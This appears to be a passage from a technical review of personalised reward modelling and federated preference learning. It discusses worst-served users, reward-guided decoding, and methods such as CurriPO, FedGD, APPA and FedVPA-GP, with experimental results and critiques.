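Putting extra weight on users with high losses made little difference. It raised accuracy for the worst-served tenth of users on PRISM by 0.4 percentage points among users in the training data and by 0.7 among new users. Restricting the extra weight to the 10% of users with the highest losses worked less well than spreading it over the top 20% or 50%, even for the worst-served users. Some of the high losses may be impossible to reduce, as with the noisy groups in worst-group training.

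### Accurate rewards can still give poor answers

Users experience a system's answers, not its reward model's accuracy. Rezk and colleagues tested how closely the two are related, using data from real people. Training a policy for every user is expensive, so they used the reward model to guide one language model as it writes. At each step, the system picks the word or word fragment v with the highest value of

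log π(v) + λ · r(v),

where π(v) is the language model's probability for v, r(v) is the user's reward for the text if it continues with v, and λ sets the strength of the guidance.

The test on TL;DR measured how often the combined score from the language model and reward model ranked a user's preferred summary above the rejected one. The methods' accuracy on this test was only weakly related to the accuracy of their reward models, with rank correlations between 0.08 and 0.31. One method's reward model predicted 77% of choices, but its combined score with the largest language model ranked only 55% of pairs correctly. The same language model ranked 65% correctly without a reward model.

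Rezk and colleagues also built a test that compares a system's output with what the user actually wrote. The system has to write a title for a researcher's abstract, and its score measures how many words the title shares with the researcher's own. With a 7-billion-parameter language model, the results were:

| Method | Reward accuracy | Word overlap with the real title |
|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | – | 45.5 |
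| Plain reward model | 85.0% | 46.0 |
| Bose and colleagues' shared features | 65.6% | 46.0 |
| Examples of the user's choices in the prompt | – | 48.9 |

A gap of 19 percentage points in reward accuracy made no difference to the titles. Putting relevant examples of the user's past choices in the prompt, with no reward model, worked better than using either reward model, but only in models with at least 3 billion parameters. The plain reward model rated the titles it had guided above the unguided ones 99.9% of the time, which shows that judging answers by the same reward that produced them can be misleading.

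These scores are averages, so they don't show whether atypical users lose most. Guidance at each step may also be an unusually hard test, because it needs sensible rewards for unfinished text, while most of the reward models learned from complete responses. Still, equal accuracy does not in general mean equal service, because accuracy records only which response has the higher reward, while the policy also depends on the size of the gap. PAFO's gap of 0.66 for the user who likes literary answers counts as correct, just as a gap of 4 would. But if β = 1 and the reference model gives both answers equally often, a policy tuned on the smaller gap gives the poetic answer 66% of the time, while the larger gap would raise this to 98%. A method that pulls unusual users towards the average could therefore predict their choices correctly and still produce a policy that often gives them the answer they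 like less.

Poddar and colleagues found that VPL's rewards could have vastly different scales for different values of z, which makes it harder to train one policy for many users. They replaced a response's reward with the average probability that the user would prefer it to other responses in the data. This put every user's rewards between 0 and 1, and policies for simulated robots performed better. Comparing users on this scale still requires a value judgement.

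### Users whose rewards are hard to optimise

Kim and Choi argue in *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) that personalisation can create a new group of underserved users, whose rewards are accurate but hard to train a policy on. Training starts from an initial policy and improves it by trying variations. If everything the policy tries gets nearly the same low reward for a user, the rewards give almost no information about how to improve it, however well the reward model ranks other behaviour.

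Kim and Choi use scripted users and train policies to control simulated robots. In the simplest test, each user wants a running robot to move at a particular speed. Satisfaction is 1 at that speed and falls quickly towards zero on either side. Each user had a separate reward model with at least 90% accuracy on held-out comparisons. Kim and Choi first trained a policy for each of 12 users in the standard way, always starting from the same random policy. Average satisfaction was 0.34, but the worst-served user's was 0.02.

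For a user who wanted a speed of 5, satisfaction stayed at 0.001 even after eight times as many training steps. Such users were hard to serve because what they wanted was far from what the initial policy did. Their preferences weren't rare, since Kim and Choi drew the target speeds evenly from a range.

Kim and Choi's method, CurriPO, uses policies trained for some users as starting points for others. It keeps every policy it has trained and scores each one under every user's reward. It then picks the worst-served user for whom at least one saved policy already works moderately well, and continues training from the best of those policies. For example, a policy that runs at moderate speed can become the starting point for a faster one. At the end, each user gets the saved policy that their reward model scores highest.

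In the test with 12 users, CurriPO raised average satisfaction to 0.51 and the worst-served user's to 0.35. With 100 users, it raised the worst-served user's satisfaction from 0.001 to 0.235. The order of training matters. For the user who wanted a speed of 5, CurriPO achieved 0.45, but training on the same rewards in a random order achieved only 0.13. CurriPO did best for the worst-served user in 15 of 16 combinations of task, population size and feedback quality. Training for 100 users took 1.6 hours, compared with 22 hours for standard training.

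Kim and Choi haven't tested the method on language models, but a similar problem could arise there. Suppose a reference model writes in a style that suits the blind user's screen reader only once in a million answers. If his reward for that style is 3 higher than for anything else and β = 1, even the ideal tuned policy uses it only about 20 times in a million. In practice, training might never produce an example of it to reward. Unlike with the simulated robots, a developer can remedy this by asking for the style in the prompt or by first training the model on written examples of it.

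CurriPO also depends on having users whose preferences lie between what the initial policy does and what the hard-to-serve user wants. For example, someone who wants a fast robot benefits from others who want slightly slower ones. If a user's preferences are far from everyone else's, no saved policy is likely to score well enough under that user's reward for training to begin.

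## What changes when preference data stay on users' devices?

A developer who wants to protect the worst-served users needs to know how badly the system serves them. In federated learning, the preference comparisons that would show this stay on users' devices. Each device can instead measure its own user's results and report a few numbers. The protection then depends on whether clients report honestly and how much they will disclose.

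### What the server can't do directly

In each round of FedAvg, clients send the server updated models, not their users' comparisons. The server therefore can't count how many users want short answers, find the user whose choices the model predicts worst, or give that user's choices more weight in training. It could give one client's model more weight in the average, but it would first have to know which client to favour.

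Some systems further limit what the server can see by using secure aggregation, which cryptographically reveals only the sum of the clients' updates. *Better Methods and Theory for Federated Learning* (2022) considers a server that wants clients with larger updates to take part more often. In the simplest case, each client can calculate its own probability of taking part from the size of its update and the sum of all clients' update sizes, which secure aggregation can provide. In other cases, the server would have to rank clients by the size of their updates, which would violate their privacy. Finding the worst-served client is also a ranking problem. By contrast, a server could calculate Park and colleagues' score Mₐ, for any finite, non-zero a, from the sum of exp(a·uᵢ) over users, without seeing any one user's utility.

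Worst-case training over clients goes back to agnostic federated learning, which Mohri, Sivek and Suresh proposed in 2019. It looks for the model θ that minimises

max over λ of Σ λ_c · L_c(θ),

where L_c is the model's average loss on client c's data and the weights λ_c are non-negative and add up to one. If the developer allows every such set of weights, the maximum puts all the weight on the client with the highest loss. This is the worst-group objective with clients in place of groups. Training raises a client's weight when its loss is high, so in the basic version the server has to know every client's loss.

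*FairFed* (2021), a method for making classifiers fairer between demographic groups, shows how to reweight clients using only secure sums. The server computes a fairness score for the whole population from a secure sum and sends it to the clients. Each client compares this score with its own, calculates its weight with the server's help, and multiplies its model by that weight before sending it. The server adds up the weighted models without seeing the individual ones.

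The same approach should work for worst-case weighting. Each client could send exp(η · L_c) to a secure sum and divide its own value by the total to get its weight. The parameter η sets how sharply the weights favour high losses. But the server would have to trust clients to report their losses honestly, because a client that overstated its loss would gain influence, just as a dishonest labeller can under the minimum rule. Secure aggregation would make the lie harder to detect.

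### A shared model that starts at chance

Reweighting matters less if each client can adapt the shared model to its own user afterwards, because the shared model then only has to be a good starting point. In *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested which kind of shared reward model adapts best. They found that a model with no better than chance accuracy can adapt better than a model trained only on users with the same tastes.

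The researchers simulated 40 clients in four groups. Clients preferred either elementary or PhD-level answers, and either humorous or serious ones. Each client had about 1,200 training comparisons and 50 test comparisons. The researchers used federated training to train a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, as a reward model for 200 rounds, with five clients taking part in each round. Every client then fine-tuned the resulting model on its own data.

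The table shows average accuracy before and after ten steps of fine-tuning. The margin is the reward for the response a client chose minus the reward for the one it rejected, so wrong predictions have negative margins.

| Shared model | Group sizes | Accuracy before | Accuracy after 10 steps | Average margin of wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data pooled on one server | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 50.45% | 52.15% | −15.77 |
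| Separate model for each true group | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 92.20% | 91.45% | −12.39 |
| FedAvg | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 50.40% | 93.45% | −2.34 |
| FedAvg | 15, 15, 5, 5 | 61.80% | 61.75% | −27.02 |
| FedAvg, sampling groups equally | 15, 15, 5, 5 | 54.95% | 92.35% | −3.65 |

Kim and colleagues explain the FedAvg result for equal groups as follows. Every client has to learn what makes an answer humorous, whether or not its user likes humour. When the server averages the clients' models, this shared knowledge accumulates, while the opposite preferences cancel out. The averaged model can tell the two answers apart but barely favours either, so a client needs only a few steps to make it favour the answer its user prefers. This fits the earlier point that users with opposite heads can still help each other learn features.

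When the groups are unequal, their preferences no longer cancel out. A margin of −2.34 means the model gives the client's actual choice a probability of about 9%. At −27.02, the probability is about one in 540 billion. Fine-tuning still moved nearly all the wrong predictions in the right direction, but ten steps corrected only 2% of them, compared with 92% when the groups were equal.

Group size is only part of the explanation, however. With unequal groups, the shared model started at 98% accuracy for clients who liked elementary, humorous answers and near 10% for those who liked PhD-level, serious ones. It had apparently learned to favour humour, even though just 20 of the 40 clients liked it. The group that liked elementary, serious answers also adapted slowly, despite having 15 members.

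The random choice of clients may have contributed. If the server draws five of the 40 clients at random, at least four share a taste in humour in about a third of rounds, and at least four prefer elementary answers in 63% of rounds. The equal-sampling version draws one client from each of the four groups and a fifth client from any group, so at most three can agree on either question. It therefore removes these lopsided draws as well as the majority's advantage.

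### Finding the groups without seeing the data

Equal sampling requires knowing the groups. Kim and colleagues' method, FedGD (federated learning with group debiasing), finds them by letting clients sort themselves:

1. The server keeps several trial models, four in the main experiments. Every 20 rounds, each client tests them all on its own validation data and joins the one with the lowest loss.
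2. Between these tests, clients train the trial model they have joined. The server samples the current groups equally.
3. Halfway through training, the server fixes the groups, discards the trial models and starts a new reward model. It samples the groups equally and gives each group's average model the same weight.
4. Each client fine-tunes the finished model on its own comparisons.

With four trial models, FedGD recovered the true groups exactly. With only two, it separated clients who liked elementary answers from those who liked PhD-level ones, but did not separate them by humour. Accuracy after ten steps was still 91%, presumably because the clients were unevenly divided only on the level of the answers.

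The smallest group in this test had five of the 40 clients, so no client had unique preferences. A client who did could easily end up in a large group, as a small minority can when the EM algorithm clusters labellers. Even perfect grouping might not help the blind user from the earlier examples, because FedGD relies on clients sharing the features that distinguish responses. If only his device learns a feature for accessibility, averaging will weaken it.

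FedGD's advantage over plain FedAvg is also mostly speed. When Kim and colleagues doubled the training to 400 rounds, FedAvg with unequal groups reached 90.55% after ten steps, compared with 92.35% for FedGD. After 80 steps, FedAvg was marginally ahead, at 93.80% to 93.75%. Speed still matters on a phone, where computation is limited. These results come from a single run of each method, so small differences mean little.

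The pooled model's poor result also needs some caution, because the model seems to have trained badly, perhaps by memorising individual comparisons. When opinion splits evenly, the reward gap that best fits pooled data is zero, but the model's average margins were about 16 in either direction. FedAvg's advantage grew as clients took more local steps between averages, but much less when the researchers cut the learning rate to a tenth.

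The evidence from real people is weaker. On summaries judged by 34 Reddit TL;DR annotators, FedGD reached 64.41% accuracy after 240 steps of fine-tuning and FedAvg reached 63.00%. With 50 test comparisons per annotator, the difference is 24 correct predictions out of 1,700. The standard deviation across annotators was 6.8 percentage points for FedGD and 9.1 for FedAvg. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 6.8 points if every annotator had the same true accuracy, so FedGD may have served these annotators more evenly. With two larger language models, however, FedGD had the wider spread, though it was again slightly more accurate on average.

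### Changing the weights as training proceeds

*APPA* tunes one policy for everyone, so clients can't correct it afterwards and the weighting matters more. Each client is a whole group, such as a country. The server's language model predicts how people would answer survey questions. Each group scores these predictions on its own machine, using a predictor of its members' opinions that the groups trained beforehand by federated learning. The group returns only the scores, and the server combines all the groups' scores into one reward for PPO.

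The rule for combining them gives more weight to groups that have done badly so far. After each round, the server updates a running score for each group,

h_g ← 0.8 · h_g + 0.2 · (the group's average reward in this round),

and calculates the group's weight for the next round as

α_g = exp((1 − h_g) / 0.1) / Σ exp((1 − h_j) / 0.1), summing over all groups j.

For two groups with running scores of 0.9 and 0.7, the weights are 12% and 88%. The combined reward for a response is log[(1/N) · Σ exp(α_g · r_g)], where N is the number of groups and r_g is group g's reward. This resembles Park and colleagues' family of formulas, but with a separate, changing weight for each group in place of one fixed a. Only negative values of a protect the worst-off, and these weights are positive, so all the protection comes from the weights being unequal. Equal weights would slightly favour groups that were already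 better served.

The server uses a plain average instead when the groups' rewards are nearly equal. Its equality index for each question is 1/(1 + CV²), where CV is the coefficient of variation of the groups' rewards. It averages this index over questions and applies a threshold of 0.99. In the ten-user example, with nine rewards of 0.9 and one of 0.1, the index is 0.92, so the unequal weights apply. With 99 rewards of 0.9 and one of 0.1, it is 0.992, and the server switches to the plain average. If 99 groups get the same positive reward and one gets zero, the index is exactly 0.99. The server could therefore use the plain average despite one badly served group whenever there are 100 or more groups.

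The experiments covered two surveys, three small language models and two tasks. In one task, the policy predicted the share of a group that would choose each answer, and in the other it ranked the answers by popularity. The table shows the mean score over groups, then the lowest group's score, for three of the twelve combinations of survey, model and task.

| Task and model | Average reward | Minimum reward | APPA |
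|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking, countries, Gemma-2-2B | 0.469 / 0.359 | 0.475 / 0.420 | 0.511 / 0.461 |
| Predicting shares, countries, Gemma-2-2B | 0.839 / 0.812 | 0.834 / 0.808 | 0.861 / 0.843 |
| Ranking, US demographic groups, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.475 / 0.270 | 0.434 / 0.294 | 0.499 / 0.285 |

The paper's headline result, a 28% improvement for the worst group over average aggregation, comes from the first row. Much of this gain restores performance lost earlier in training, when fine-tuning on the most common answers cut the original Gemma model's worst-group score from 0.434 to 0.329. APPA improved on the original model's score by about 6%. In the second row, it improved on average aggregation by about 4%.

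Training on the minimum sometimes did better for the worst group, as in the last row. When Qwen3-0.6B predicted answer shares for US groups, training on the minimum also gave the higher mean score, 0.823 to APPA's 0.780. All these scores measure agreement with the predictors that supplied the rewards, not directly with people's survey answers. If a predictor misjudged a small group, APPA could score well for that group while serving it badly.

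### A personal variable on each device

*Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (Koo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) adapts variational preference learning (VPL) to federated data. VPL describes each user with a set of numbers, z. When a client has few comparisons, training may barely move its distribution over z away from the standard one, so every client can end up with much the same z and no effective personalisation.

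Their method, FedVPA-GP, replaces the standard distribution with a mixture of other clients' distributions. For client i, the mixture is

pᵢ(z) = Σ wᵢⱼ · N(z; μⱼ, σⱼ²), summing over other clients j,

where N is a normal distribution, and μⱼ and σⱼ² are the mean and variance that client j reports. Each client learns its own weights wᵢⱼ, so it can rely mainly on clients like itself. The server also clusters the clients' means, and a further training term pulls each client's z towards a reference point for its cluster.

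Koo and colleagues tested FedVPA-GP on a dataset of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, giving each client only one of the two kinds. GPT-4o judged the tuned policies against a fixed baseline. With Qwen-2 0.5B and ten clients, FedVPA-GP won 66% of comparisons on helpfulness and 89% on harmlessness. A direct federated version of VPL won 62% and 85%, and FedBiscuit, an earlier method that tunes one policy for everyone, won 49% and 75%. With 100 clients, each of which had less data, FedVPA-GP's advantage over federated VPL on helpfulness fell from four percentage points to two.

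FedVPA-GP also performed nearly as well when the groups were unequal in size. Its win rate on harmlessness was 87% when only two of the ten clients had harmlessness data, compared with 89% when the clients were evenly divided. FedBiscuit's win rate fell from 75% to 70%. FedVPA-GP's result is a little surprising because its server uses balanced clustering. If that means clusters of equal size, three of the eight majority clients must have shared the minority's reference point.

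It is hard to tell how much of this is personalisation. In the published formula, z adds one amount to the score of the response in position A and another to the score of the response in position B, whatever the responses contain. For a client with a fixed z, this can only favour a position. Swapping the two responses would give the advantage to the other one, so the formula can't make one client prefer helpful answers and another harmless ones. The win rates aren't enough to show personalisation either, since a single policy can become both more helpful and more harmless. The clients also had different kinds of comparisons, and may not have disagreed about any particular pair.

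### What the server learns anyway

These methods keep raw comparisons on the device, but they work by sending the server other information about preferences. FedGD reveals to the server which clients chose the same trial model. In FedVPA-GP, each client sends the server 64 numbers describing z, which the server passes on to other clients. In Koo and colleagues' plots, these values clearly separate the two kinds of client. In APPA, the server receives every group's score for every response. Those scores reveal little about any individual when the group is a country, but they would be a detailed record of one person's tastes if each group were a single user.

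This could harm atypical users most. A client that forms a group of its own is easy to single out, and equal sampling would select it in every round. Even in Kim and colleagues' experiment with unequal groups, equal sampling selects each client in a group of five in about 22% of rounds and each client in a group of 15 in about 9%, so each minority user does more than twice as much computing.

A single upload can be enough to compare clients. Mestoukirdi, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *User-Centric Federated Learning*, have every client compute the gradient of its loss for the same initial model, which shows how its data would change that model. The server measures the squared distance Δᵢⱼ between the gradients of clients i and j. When it builds client i's personal model, it gives client j's model a weight proportional to

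nⱼ · exp(−Δᵢⱼ / (2σᵢσⱼ)),

where nⱼ is client j's number of examples, and σᵢ and σⱼ measure the noise in the two gradients. This is a practical version of the weighting that Scaman and colleagues analyse, in which a client unlike all the others relies almost entirely on its own data.

### Measuring the worst-served client

Kim and colleagues report the mean and spread across clients and separate curves for the four groups, but no result for the worst-served client. Koo and colleagues report win rates for each type of preference. APPA's lowest score is for a single client, but that client is a whole country or demographic group.

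Mestoukirdi and colleagues report both the average accuracy and the worst user's accuracy in image classification. The table compares FedAvg with their method. The last task is the closest to opposed preferences because groups of users had conflicting labels for the same pictures.

| Task | FedAvg, average | FedAvg, worst user | User-centric, average | User-centric, worst user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
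| Handwriting, different mix of characters for each user | 76.7% | 68.9% | 79.4% | 73.2% |
| Handwriting, images also rotated for some groups | 70.5% | 67.5% | 79.7% | 76.4% |
| Photographs, conflicting labels | 24.2% | 19.6% | 49.1% | 48.8% |

In the first task, the method raised average accuracy by 2.7 percentage points and the worst user's accuracy by 4.3, so reporting only the average would have understated its benefit.

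Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Linear Speedup of Personalized Federated Reinforcement Learning with Shared Representations*, offer a measure that preference researchers could adapt. Their agents learn a shared representation and personal weights, much like users with their own heads, and use them to predict how much reward they will collect from each state of their environment. The measure is

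max over agents i of E[(fᵢ(s) − Vᵢ(s))²],

where fᵢ(s) is agent i's prediction for state s, Vᵢ(s) is the true value, and the expectation weights states by how often that agent visits them. A method scores well only if it serves every agent well. The main theorem, by contrast, bounds a quantity that averages the errors in agents' personal weights. In experiments with two to ten agents, training one model for everyone needed little computation but had a high worst-case error. Separate training had almost no error but needed much more computation, and the shared representation kept both low. When Xiong and colleagues made the agents' environments more different, the worst-case error rose for all three personalised methods they compared, though least for theirs.

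For preferences, the measure would have to compare predicted and true gaps in reward between options, because the level of a reward is arbitrary. Researchers know the true gaps only for simulated users. For real users, they could report the highest error rate of any user on held-out comparisons, but they would need many more comparisons per user than Kim and colleagues had. Even if all 34 annotators had a true accuracy of 64%, the lowest score on 50 comparisons would be about 50% on average, by chance.

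With enough test data, a server could find the highest error rate without learning whose it is. It would ask every client whether its error rate is above 50%. Each client would answer 1 for yes or 0 for no, and the server would receive only the secure sum. If the sum is zero, the server would ask about 25% next, and otherwise about 75%. Seven questions would locate the worst client's error rate to within one percentage point, if the clients answer truthfully.
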